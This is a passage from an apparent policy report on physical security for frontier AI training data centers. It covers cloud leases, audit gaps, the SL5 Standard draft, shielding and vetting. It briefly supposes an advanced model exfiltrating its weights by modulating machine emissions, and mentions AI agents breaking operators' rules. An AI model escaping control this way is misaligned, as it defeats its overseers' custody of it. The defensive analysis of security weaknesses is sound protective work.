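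The objection to withholding security details is that outsiders have to take the company's word for them. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with all full-time employees and must show the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see those reports in full. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, which provides a check, but most of them have probably never been inside the data centers that hold the weights. Sharing the details more widely would give more people information worth stealing.

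A developer can publish some details of its physical security and keep others secret. Microsoft publishes how long it keeps video and where it screens people for metal, and Google describes how its alarms can wipe a machine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published the detection rate it expects from a perimeter and how often to test it. An AI developer could also disclose whether outside testers tried to enter its training sites in the past year, how many got in, and whether it fixed the problems they found, without naming a site or describing a route.

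## When the building belongs to a cloud provider

A developer can send testers into a training site only if it controls the site or the owner agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic generally need the owner's agreement. Another company owns every site where Epoch AI lists either of them as a user.

### Who owns and guards the current sites

Epoch AI's data show who owned five developers' main sites in late 2026:

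| Developer | Site | Owner | Other AI developers on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | Oracle | None listed |
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | Amazon | None listed |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | None listed |
| Anthropic | Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | G42 |
| Google | New Albany, Council Bluffs and others | Google | None listed |
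| Meta | Prometheus | Meta | None listed |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |

"Owner" here seems to mean the owner of the chips. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips but a joint venture owns the buildings, so the table doesn't show who hires the guards. The operator usually hires them. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, guidance from the UK's protective security agency, makes the operator responsible for the perimeter, the site and the building in most arrangements. Operators often contract out this work. Salute, a contractor that supplies guards among other services, works for 80% of data center operators worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government.

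At some sites, even the tenant is unknown. Epoch AI expected a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have nearly as much computing power as Abilene by mid-November, but it lists neither an owner nor a user for the chips there. The campus is named after QTS, a company that rents out data centers.

Colocation seems to play only a small part in frontier training. A map by Globaia shows about 12,400 SpaceXAI chips at a QTS site in Atlanta, probably under a colocation arrangement. Those chips have less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

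Anthropic may not be in charge of the guards either under Anthropic Direct, its plan for its own data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing the company's stock market filing, that outside partners will obtain the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease computing from them. One partner is Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced in August. Funds run by Macquarie and GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, will own Theseus, which will develop and operate purpose-built sites and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's search for someone to manage guard companies suggests that it wants a role in guarding some sites, but the size of that role will depend on the leases.

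### Shared responsibility and inherited controls

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider guards the building and maintains the machines, while the customer protects what it runs on them, including its data, user accounts and usually its encryption keys.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist for organizations that build AI systems, reflects this division. For the design phase, it has one list for computing on an organization's own premises and another for computing in the cloud. Four of the eight on-premises controls are physical. They call for:

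- limiting entry to sensitive areas
- guards, badges, biometric readers and surveillance
- cameras and entry logs, with records kept for 90 days
- secure storage, tracking and destruction of old hardware

None of the six cloud controls is physical, so a cloud customer could complete the list without asking who guards the building. The closest to a physical control is advice to store sensitive data in "secure cloud environments". A separate list about staff, which applies in both cases, includes requiring more than one form of identification at critical areas.

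When a customer is audited, it can list the provider's guards and badge readers among its own safeguards and give its auditors the provider's audit report as evidence. Safeguards that the provider runs but the customer counts as its own are called inherited controls. The practice is sensible because a provider with thousands of customers can't let each one's auditors inspect its buildings, and the visits would themselves be a security risk.

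Inherited security becomes less reliable when it passes through several companies. At Abilene, OpenAI could inherit physical security from Oracle, which could inherit it from Crusoe. A SOC 2 audit lets a company leave a supplier's controls out of its report if it discloses the omission. If the chip owner's report left out the building and the landlord's report did not yet cover it, the developer would have an accurate report from each company, but no auditor would have checked the building's security.

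### What the audits examine

Providers mostly rely on three kinds of audit:

| Audit | What it examines | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a company's controls met criteria set by the US accountants' institute and worked in practice | Usually 3 to 12 months |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks, within a scope it chooses | Three-year certificate, with checks at least yearly |
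| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets US federal requirements based on SP 800-53 | Full assessment first, then yearly assessments and monthly reports |

SOC 2 auditors mostly check samples. To check that a site cancels badges promptly, they might pick 25 people who left in the past year and compare each person's last day with the badge records. If the site canceled 5% of badges late, a sample of 25 would miss every late case about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). A provider with many buildings may also show auditors only some of them.

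Much of the evidence consists of documents. For the control on managing audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* tells auditors to examine the provider's policy and determine whether it has set up audit programs. Documents are well suited to checking that control, but they are weaker evidence of whether a guard responds to an alarm.

None of the three audits tests a site against a particular class of attacker, so a provider can pass all of them without showing that it could stop a foreign intelligence service. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used standards with the needs of a single-tenant training site and found that they were not designed for AI training. On the physical side, the standards rarely require enough protection against signals leaking from equipment,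 except in classified settings. The foundation still considers many of the controls a sound base.

The audits also don't normally include tests in which people try to get past a building's physical defenses. SP 800-53 has an optional control for such tests, but NIST leaves it out of all three of its baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. FedRAMP builds on those baselines. In 2025 it began trying out a faster process that relies more on automated evidence, which is better suited to checking software settings than physical barriers such as fences.

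Audit reports also leave a gap for new buildings. A Type II report covers a period of normal operation, so a hall that opened last month cannot have one yet. An auditor can describe the hall's controls on a single date (a Type I report), but this does not show that they work. On a campus where some halls are running while others are being built, the newest halls have the shortest operating record and the most construction workers nearby.

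Governments could fill some of these gaps. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, sets out a plan to designate data centers as essential services. Sites above a certain size would need "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and the communications regulator Ofcom would oversee them. The US government had signaled no similar plan by April, according to Bloomberg Government, so owners still set most physical requirements themselves. RAND has outlined four ways to check developers' security: government-enforced standards, federal authorization of developers, certification by an industry group, or self-regulation with government help.

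### Four controls in four kinds of building

A tenant's influence varies by control. Each cell below lists who usually sets the rule, who carries it out and who can check it, in that order. Contracts can change any of these.

| Control | Owned campus | Leased single-tenant building | Colocation | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter monitoring | Developer / its guards / developer | Landlord and tenant, in the lease / operator / tenant, if the lease allows | Landlord / its guards / auditors, and tenants on visits | Provider / provider / auditors |
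| Hall access | Developer / its guards / developer | Tenant / operator / tenant, from door logs | Landlord for the hall, tenant for its cage / the same / each for its own part | Provider / provider / auditors |
| Exit screening | Developer / its guards / developer | Landlord and tenant, in the lease / operator / tenant, by testing it | Landlord / its guards / auditors | Provider / provider / auditors |
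| Incident notice | Developer and the law / its control room / developer | Lease and the law / operator / tenant, if it receives the alarms | Contract and the law / landlord / tenant, for its cage only | Contract and the law / provider / auditors, from samples |

A provider's campus with one large customer, such as New Carlisle, falls between a leased building and a cloud region. The customer has no lease but is important enough to negotiate.

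A developer that owns its campus can order a test of the fence sensors at any time, but a colocation landlord has to satisfy many tenants with different concerns. The UK's National Protective Security Authority advises that security at colocation sites should meet customers' expectations and attract new customers. This gives the landlord more reason to spend money on what people notice during a tour, such as an imposing gate, than to fix a faulty sensor at the back of the site.

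NPSA warns that in shared halls, people unknown to a customer may work close to its equipment. A sole tenant can avoid this by approving everyone on the access list. But the operator still runs the badge system, and its administrators can add names without the tenant's approval. To notice such additions, the tenant would need regular copies of both the door logs and the badge system's record of changes.

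Exit screening is probably hardest in colocation, where tenants are allowed to remove their own machines. Guards have to establish who owns a server as well as whether it may leave. In a cloud region, the provider owns all the machines, so any machine leaving without a removal permit is suspicious.

**Incident notice.** A developer that doesn't run the control room learns only about the incidents that the operator must report or chooses to. Bloomberg Government counts more than 50 state breach notification laws, along with federal rules, that may require companies to disclose some incidents. The state laws mainly protect personal data, so a theft of model weights might not trigger them, and an attempted break-in that got no further than a cut fence almost certainly wouldn't. The contract therefore has to specify which incidents the operator must report to the developer and how soon. If it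 allows 72 hours, the notice will help an investigation but come far too late to stop a theft.

### Experience against secrecy

Large providers have guarded data centers for many years and can afford specialists in everything from locks to drive destruction. Some publish their layers of protection in more detail than any AI developer does. A developer that took over a building would have to hire people with that experience, and Anthropic has described its own data center security team as still being built. Providers also have a strong commercial reason to prevent theft, since one proven case could drive away customers everywhere.

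Renting from several providers also limits the damage from sabotage. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across different providers' chips. If it used five equal sites, losing one would remove a fifth of its capacity. But using more sites can raise the risk of theft, because each site that holds a full copy of the weights is another place to steal them. If five such sites each independently had a 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 5%.

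Any data center needs technicians to replace failed parts, but renting from a provider adds other people around them, such as the provider's managers, the landlord's badge administrators and a guard contractor that answers to neither the developer nor its auditors. *Data Centre Security*, the full British guidance for owners, warns that employers may skip checks on contractors when time is short, and that a contractor may also be working for a competitor. It recommends screening contractors as thoroughly as employees.

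Some providers compete with the AI developers that rent from them. In its filing, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use it to compete. SpaceX trains its Grok-5 model at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents chips, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Under the contract, Anthropic still owns its models and data. Ownership would give it a strong claim in court if they were stolen, but would not help it detect the theft.

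NPSA advises against labeling racks, rooms, uniforms and buildings, so that an intruder can't tell whose machines are where. This secrecy also makes it harder for the public, and sometimes the tenant, to judge how well a site is protected.

### What a tenant can ask for before signing

A tenant has the most influence before it signs a contract. About 80% of Anthropic's contractual obligations are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). If Anthropic found an unguarded door at a site covered by one of these contracts, it could complain but would probably have to keep paying.

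The SpaceX agreements are more flexible. Once their initial terms end in early 2027, either side can leave with 90 days' notice (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, 2026). One customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so SpaceX has good reason to consider its requests. But SpaceX can also cancel, and a developer that has to move its models in 90 days may have little time to inspect the new site.

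British guidance says operators should share security details under a non-disclosure agreement when customers are comparing bids. *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, from CPNI (NPSA's predecessor), adds that visiting in person is the best way to check those details. CPNI's *The data hall* suggests asking for fault and maintenance records, and for enough detail about unplanned outages to spot suspicious patterns. For example, repeated power failures in the same row of racks might be caused by bad wiring or by someone opening machines.

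Data Center Dynamics thought experienced operators would find the British guidance too general to be of much use. This matters less for tenants, who can turn each general point into a contract term with a number. The agreement could set a maximum response time, a deadline for repairing cameras and a minimum number of guards on each shift. It could also let the tenant send its own testers and inspect without notice, because staff can prepare for a visit they know about, as the leaked test at Y-12 showed.

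A developer that can't get acceptable terms can keep its most valuable models elsewhere, or wait. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Those safeguards may not have been physical, but a developer could also hold back a model because a building is poorly secured.

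### Cages, guards and alarms of its own

NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a summary for tenants' senior leaders, says tenants are responsible for limiting who can reach their equipment, however secure the building is. It suggests that they discuss adding their own detection in the rack, room or hall. CPNI recommends that tenants ask for all their racks to be placed together, which makes a cage practical and shortens the cables between racks.

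These inner layers protect better against spies than against armed robbers. For a forced attack, NPSA recommends detecting intruders as early as possible and delaying them until responders arrive. For a covert one, it recommends concentrating barriers, access control and detection close to the asset, because a spy who gets noticed has usually failed. In the earlier path calculation, an alarm at the inner barrier came too late for guards who needed 300 seconds to respond. The same alarm would still expose a technician who opened the wrong rack at night, provided it went to the tenant as well as the operator.

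A tenant can also post its own guard at the hall door. At the 2007 cost of $175,000 per guard, one post staffed in three shifts would cost $525,000 a year. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under its first contract with SpaceX, so a year of guarding would cost as much as 18 minutes of rent. But the tenant's and the provider's guards need a single plan for who commands during an alarm, or they may repeat the confusion between contractors at Y-12.

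From SL3 upward, RAND's 2024 scale requires someone other than the building's owner to handle physical security. Read strictly, this rule prevents a developer in an ordinary cloud region from reaching SL3, however good the provider's guards are. The provider could meet the requirement by hiring a high-end security company or letting the tenant bring one.

The tenant may also want a say over which of the operator's staff can enter its hall. It could ask for a short list of named technicians, proof that each has passed the same checks as the tenant's own employees, and the right to reject anyone. A short list reduces the number of possible insiders but can slow repairs when the listed technicians are off duty. An emergency rule can let others in with an escort, as long as the operator tells the tenant immediately.

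### Meet-me rooms and cable chambers

Some weak points lie outside the tenant's hall. One is the meet-me room, where telecom companies connect their networks to one another and to customers' racks. NPSA regards this room as part of a customer's boundary, even though the customer does not control it. Traffic there may be unencrypted, and technicians from several companies need access. A training campus with one tenant has fewer networks to connect, but telecom technicians still need to enter the room where outside cables arrive.

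*Data Centre Security* lists eight matters that an operator should be ready to explain to customers:

- access control, including escorts and checks that work matches the order
- criteria for approving or refusing access
- intrusion detection and cameras
- searches on entry and exit
- types of rack
- rack locks and control of keys
- racks that don't reveal whose data they carry
- destruction of old equipment

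One question in the guidance is whether the operator or the tenants watch the cameras live. If each side assumes that the other does, nobody is watching. The operator may refuse to let customers see the room's security arrangements in person, but should still give them details and assurances under a non-disclosure agreement. A tenant may therefore have to rely on those assurances for this room, even if it has inspected everything else.

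Cables reach the building through underground chambers with covers like those in a street. NPSA calls the covers an important and often overlooked part of a data center, and recommends putting them in safe locations, locking them and monitoring them for tampering. If a tenant encrypts its traffic before it leaves the hall, a hidden device in a chamber or meet-me room would collect only scrambled data. Encryption doesn't stop someone from cutting the cable, so NPSA also recommends physically separate routes into the site.

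The tenant also depends on the building management system, the computers that control cooling and ventilation. NPSA suggests asking whether the system connects to customers' networks and whether staff run it from a secure area.

### Keys and confidential computing

A tenant that can't control the building can try to make its data there useless to a thief. The simplest way is to keep the encryption keys on its own hardware, away from the provider's site, and release them only when a job needs them. A drive stolen from the storeroom would then be unreadable unless the thief also stole the keys from the other location. If an alarm sounded, the tenant could stop releasing keys without asking the provider.

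Confidential computing, which RAND's checklist recommends, is meant to extend this protection to weights in use. Before the tenant sends a key, the chip produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The tenant's key server sends the key only if the signature and the software are both correct. If this works, the provider's administrators can run the machine without being able to read the model, and the tenant has to trust the chip's maker instead of everyone with badge access to the building.

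Physical attacks are still the weak point, because chip makers commonly exclude them from their threat models, the lists of attacks that a product should withstand. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that would let a fake machine pass the signature check. Both companies exclude such attacks from their threat models for these products.

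Confidential computing can remove a tenant's need to trust the provider's remote administrators, but not yet its need to trust the people who can open a server. Those people need time at an open machine to tamper with it, and the tenant's cameras, rack alarms and a rule against working alone make it harder for them to get that time.

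## Security standards written for AI data centers, 2025 and 2026

Cloud audits and the British guidance for owners treat a training site like any other data center. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found that no standard existed specifically for such sites. By December 2026, a NIST draft on the computers and a nonprofit task force's draft on the rooms that hold them had partly filled the gap.

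### The federal draft stops at the computers

Guo and Tomlinson published their NIST draft, SP 800-239, on July 27, 2026, and invited comments until September 25. The draft leaves everything outside the computing environment, including the perimeter and staff, to a "correlative initiative". NIST does not appear to have published a draft from that initiative by early December.

Work on a security standard for AI data centers has begun. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the web page for a two-day online workshop in July 2026, lists facility construction, physical security and personnel among the topics. According to the agenda (NIST, 2026), Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data center security standard, and two people from a Department of War supercomputing program led a session on facilities.

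SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements in federal contracts. Future NIST rules on fences and doors could apply to training sites through such contracts, because the large cloud providers sell to the government.

Other official documents from 2026 also don't cover the physical security of the building. In June, the European standards body ETSI published requirements for AI computing platforms that cover matters such as account access, encryption and the recovery of interrupted training, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports on ten voluntary practices for incidents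 during AI training, but these concern AI agents that break their operators' rules, not intruders.

### The SL5 Standard and its attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed rules for the building. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, sets out what the highest of RAND's five security levels would require. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, published it.

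Like RAND's SL5, the draft is meant to defend against a top-priority state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect that developer's research, software and training data as well as its model weights. They also aim to keep models unaltered and available, goals that RAND's 2024 study did not cover.

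The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. It contains 43 controls, nearly all additions to entries in SP 800-53. Only three belong to that catalog's physical family: limits on unescorted entry, vestibules, and protection against signals that equipment gives off. Most of the building rules are in a separate chapter because SP 800-53 has no equivalent.

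Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, as did a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. The unfinished list of contributors includes the security chief of the cloud provider Fluidstack, but nobody identified as a current employee of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Crusoe. Those four companies control many of the buildings that would have to change.

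### Red zones

The draft models its buildings on SCIFs, the accredited rooms of US intelligence agencies. ICD 705, a 2010 directive, and its supporting standards set the rules for SCIF construction, alarms and entry. Thiergart and colleagues apply a subset of these rules and replace "classified information" with the developer's models and secrets.

A red zone is an area where staff may store or process protected information. A black zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building. Every machine on the protected network and every desk where someone uses that network must be in a red zone, even if the desk is in an office in San Francisco. Within the protected network, the systems with direct access to the weights form separate "weight enclaves" with stricter rules.

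The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form one continuous barrier, so nobody can climb over a partition above a suspended ceiling or crawl beneath a raised floor. Air ducts, power lines and sprinkler pipes must not leave gaps where they pass through it. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block radio and optical signals. The walls must muffle sound to prevent eavesdropping.

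The parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on which threats a developer prioritizes. An eavesdropper could learn a training method from a conversation but could not get a terabyte of weights that way, so a developer concerned only with theft of weights might need less soundproofing. The draft does not match each rule to a threat, so two sites with quite different walls could both claim to follow it.

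Red zones protect information better than they protect the power supply. Substations and chillers can stand outside the red zone because they hold no model data. The draft lists availability among its aims but sets no rules for guarding this equipment.

### TEMPEST shielding

TEMPEST measures keep attackers from reading data from a machine's radio signals or power use. In red zones, the draft requires radio shielding and power-conditioning equipment, and allows only wired connections.

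It also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment. Read literally, the ban would include the cameras that Microsoft points at the front and back of every rack. The rule comes from a control on conferencing devices, so the drafters may not have meant to include security cameras, but the text makes no exception for them.

Racks that run the most sensitive models need their own shielded enclosures, which must weaken signals from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, letting through one part in 10 billion of their power. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a building contractor's summary, lists a minimum of 40 decibels for a whole SCIF under the newest rules, which lets through one part in 10,000.

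In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If an attacker could detect an unshielded machine's signal from 100 meters away, 40 decibels of shielding would force them to come within about 1 meter, and 100 decibels within 1 millimeter. The formula is inaccurate at such short range, but the attacker would have to be practically touching the rack. Thiergart and colleagues also give a reason for shielding that is specific to AI: an advanced model might deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send data out.

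Shielding a training hall is harder than shielding an office because any metal pipe or cable that crosses the shield can carry signals out. DAVIS Construction describes fitting non-conducting sections where pipes and ducts enter a SCIF. A full building at Abilene needs about 700 racks, each with coolant, power and network lines, so shielding every rack would mean treating thousands of openings. The draft leaves open whether shielding of less than 100 decibels would be enough.

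*Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a 2025 update to ICD 705, the US government directive on facilities for classified intelligence, as the largest in 15 years, with significant changes on radio and electromagnetic threats. The SL5 draft still cites the 2010 directive and construction specifications from March 2020, which predate the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

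### Entry and alarms

The draft requires an access control vestibule, more than one form of identification, and sensors that detect tailgating at every entrance to and exit from a red zone. If this includes fire exits, the requirement conflicts with the need to let people out immediately, and the draft doesn't explain how to reconcile the two.

Only people at the top of a five-tier vetting scale may enter a red zone unescorted. Everyone else, including staff one tier below and engineers from the chip vendor, needs an escort from the top tier the whole time, and the site must log what the escorted person does. The two-person integrity rule requires two authorized people to be present at all times.

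Under two-person integrity, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. If 2% of top-tier staff were willing to steal and the site paired people at random, both members would be willing in only 0.04% of pairs. A spy agency could defeat this by recruiting two colleagues who often work together, so NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff in its text on the related rule for sensitive commands.

The rule requires a lot of staff. If all eight buildings at Abilene have four halls each, as the second one does, keeping two people in every hall around the clock in three shifts would take 192 people, before allowing for weekends or leave. Locking the halls between repairs would take fewer people, but data centers where hardware fails daily may have little time between repairs.

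Researchers without top-tier clearance would also need an escort to work at any desk on the protected network, since all of those desks are in a red zone. The task force may intend a milder rule for offices, but this draft does not contain one.

Red zones need sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. After an alarm, responders have 5 minutes to arrive if the material is in open storage and 15 minutes if it is in closed storage. In a SCIF, closed storage means that staff lock everything in government-approved containers when they leave. Server racks can't run inside such containers, so a training hall is closer to open storage and the 5-minute limit should apply, although this is not in the draft.

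In the earlier path calculation, guards had a 99% chance of interrupting the intruder if they needed 5 minutes to respond, and no chance if they needed 15. The draft sets no minimum delay for doors and walls, so a designer still has to find the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm leaves guards enough time to respond.

### Cables and couriers

Thiergart and colleagues require data from a weight enclave, even if encrypted, to travel through hardened conduit with alarms when it leaves the red zone, for example on its way to the next building. The rules for SCIFs require this only for unencrypted data. Protecting encrypted data too would help if an attacker had stolen a key.

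Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data, as in RAND's SL3 option, so that sending out a model would take impractically long.

This also stops the developer from sending its own models. To move one to another site, staff have to copy it to encrypted drives and transport them. The draft gives a speculative example of sites that train a model together and exchange updates by courier once a day. Two sites that each sent one shipment a day would make 730 shipments a year.

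Exit searches are meant to stop drives from leaving, but each shipment takes some out. Guards who see drives leave every day will come to expect them, and a thief only has to add one drive to a shipment or swap in an unencrypted one. A guard can't tell by looking whether a drive is encrypted.

The draft specifies only "appropriate physical safeguards". In practice, these would have to start at the machine that writes the drives. Two people could authorize each copy, and the machine could encrypt everything it writes and record each drive's serial number. The two people would then seal the drives in a container, and the exit guard would check the container against that record. The encryption key should be sent separately, and only after the receiving site has confirmed that the right drives arrived. That site also has to inspect the drives before connecting them, because states have used portable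 drives to get malware into isolated networks.

### The draft's open questions

Thiergart and colleagues list what they have not resolved and ask for evidence that might change the requirements. These are the questions that most affect the building and its equipment:

| Open question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Can encryption protect long-distance links between enclaves against a state? | Whether sites can train a model together without couriers |
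| Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building? | Whether a developer can convert part of an existing site |
| How much must shielded racks weaken signals? | The design and cost of every rack in an enclave |
| Which TEMPEST category should a red zone fall into? | How much protection the building itself needs |
| How should red zones share power, cooling and fire suppression? | Whether one fault or attack can affect several zones |
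| How low should the limit on outgoing data be? | How often staff have to ship drives |
| How can a site keep running if an encryptor fails and blocks all traffic? | Whether one broken device can cut a site off |
| Will chips with the required protections be ready in time? | Whether 2028 or 2029 is realistic |

The paper also raises three questions: whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, whether private vetting is good enough, and whether a company can accredit its own building.

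The task force has continued work on the building rules. At the NIST workshop, its staff member Luis Cosio was due to present "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers.

### How four other proposals compare

Four other organizations have published proposals that overlap with the SL5 draft. Like the draft, IAPS and the Foundation for American Innovation start from the view that existing standards do not fit AI training. The foundation gives the example of checkpoints, which are saved during training so that a run can recover from a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards don't sufficiently cover who may access it. The foundation adds that physical attacks and attacks on power and cooling controls matter more once a site plans to defend against capable states.

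IAPS would develop a standard in phases, starting with a baseline of current best practice. Thiergart and colleagues start with the hardest measures because these take longest. Starting with the baseline would improve protection against ordinary criminals sooner, but developers would meanwhile construct buildings without space for vestibules or shielding. Developers could combine the two approaches, using SL5 to guide new buildings and the baseline for daily operations. RAND may supply an intermediate standard, since the NIST workshop also included a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

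*Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, covers data centers in general. It recommends involving security staff before a company buys land or signs a lease, so that they can consider threats, neighbors and the legal jurisdiction. It also recommends using formal risk assessments to guide spending. Unlike the SL5 draft, which specifies the attacker to plan for, it leaves that decision to each owner.

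The association and the task force also differ on how many suppliers to use. The Security Industry Association recommends "Fewer systems, fewer vendors, fewer vulnerabilities." The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Using fewer vendors suits doors and cameras because it reduces maintenance and the number of outsiders with access, but a second vendor is worth the extra work where a single hidden flaw could expose a model.

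RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is the most optimistic of the four. It describes purpose-built SL5 sites that run finished models, with one-way data links and software whose critical parts are mathematically verified. RAND concludes that companies could build such sites today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The two views are compatible because RAND's design is for a facility that does much less than a training site. The facility would run fixed software and have limited connections and physical access, while researchers at a training site change their code constantly. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also advises starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim that the technology is ready has not yet been tested in a working building.

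### Can a developer add these features later?

Thiergart and colleagues argue that companies cannot retrofit measures with long lead times at short notice. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend building security in from the start, because this lowers the cost of fixing problems later. The argument is strong for shielding, because builders adding it to a running hall would have to work on the walls, ceiling and every pipe around thousands of chips, probably with outside contractors in the room. Protections in the chips themselves are even harder to add later, since chipmakers have to design them in before manufacturing begins. According to the draft, current Nvidia chips depend partly on the server's main processor for protection.

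Other measures need no construction. A site with enough vetted staff could introduce two-person integrity, device bans and more frequent inspections within weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some improvements could come relatively quickly with coordinated effort. The task force's goal of activating SL5 within six months depends on the developer building the expensive parts years ahead and starting the burdensome routines only when it needs them.

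A developer could also upgrade only part of a campus. If an enclave in a separate room or building is enough, the developer could leave the older halls alone and put its most sensitive models in a new hall. That would work for storing and running models, but less well for a training run that needs the whole campus. New Carlisle is due to get 14 more buildings in 2028, so decisions made over the next year or so could determine what is possible there at the task force's deadline.

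### Money and research speed

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for an SL5 training site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, personnel and facilities. For ordinary SCIFs, the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) reports that most companies spent much of 2025 deciding which secure areas were critical enough to invest in under the revised ICD 705.

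About a third of Abilene's $31.2 billion capital cost, or $10 billion, went on things other than computing hardware. If red zones raised that part by 10%, which is only a guess, they would add about $1 billion, or 3% of the total. If the remaining $21 billion of hardware lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $11 million, so opening three months late would also cost about $1 billion. Developers may therefore have as much reason to worry about delays as about construction costs.

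Slower research may be the bigger drawback. In a weight enclave, programmers can't write and try out code interactively, because all code needs testing and a digital signature before it runs. The draft eases this by allowing less restricted experiments elsewhere on the protected network, where AI models can write and run code in confined environments. Training across distant sites may be impossible, though some developers already want to do it because no single site has enough power.

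The protected network also has no outside connections, so a developer could not sell access to a model over the internet while keeping every copy at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect this restriction to matter less once models are worth more for automated research than for selling access. Until then, a developer that kept its best model entirely at SL5 would give up revenue, while competitors could keep selling access to theirs.

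### Who accredits the building and vets the staff?

A government official must accredit a SCIF before it can open. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility instead. Self-accreditation is fast and needs no new law or government office, but it lets the people responsible for the building judge their own work, and they may be under pressure to open on time. A government department with far more inspection experience than any AI company gave Y-12 good ratings shortly before its break-in.

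The draft questions whether self-accreditation gives meaningful assurance. Self-accreditation is closest to self-regulation, one of four ways RAND has outlined to check developers' security. An industry body that certified sites could offer more independence without a new law, if developers could not choose their own inspectors. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, recommending that the government make AI data centers a critical infrastructure sector with federal baselines for physical security. But it also says that overlapping regulations already slow construction.

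A rented building complicates accreditation because the draft doesn't specify whether the AI developer's or the landlord's security officer signs. The developer knows what protection its models need but doesn't control the building. Stolley and colleagues warn that the 2025 changes to ICD 705 will substantially affect landlords, property developers and tenants of SCIFs. A tenant that wants a red zone would need lease terms similar to those for a SCIF, including permission to shield the rooms and a right to inspect them.

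The draft also transfers vetting from the government to companies. Staff would fill in a private version of the SF-86, the form used to apply for US security clearances. For the two highest tiers, the company would also interview applicants and people who know them. It would repeat the checks every 13 months for the top tier and every 18 months for the lowest.

Thiergart and colleagues call this vetting the closest a private company can feasibly get to a security clearance, but they doubt that it is strong enough. A company can check only sources it may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. The draft suggests that developers might get help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law.

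The draft does not settle how government vetting would screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad, groups that would include many AI researchers. Continuous monitoring may also conflict with privacy laws in California and Illinois. A clearance does not guarantee that someone will protect secrets. Edward Snowden held one when he copied secret files from the National Security Agency. Government checks would probably catch some recruits that a company would miss, but a site would still need two-person integrity and exit searches for those who pass.

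## Guards, staff training and the response to an intrusion

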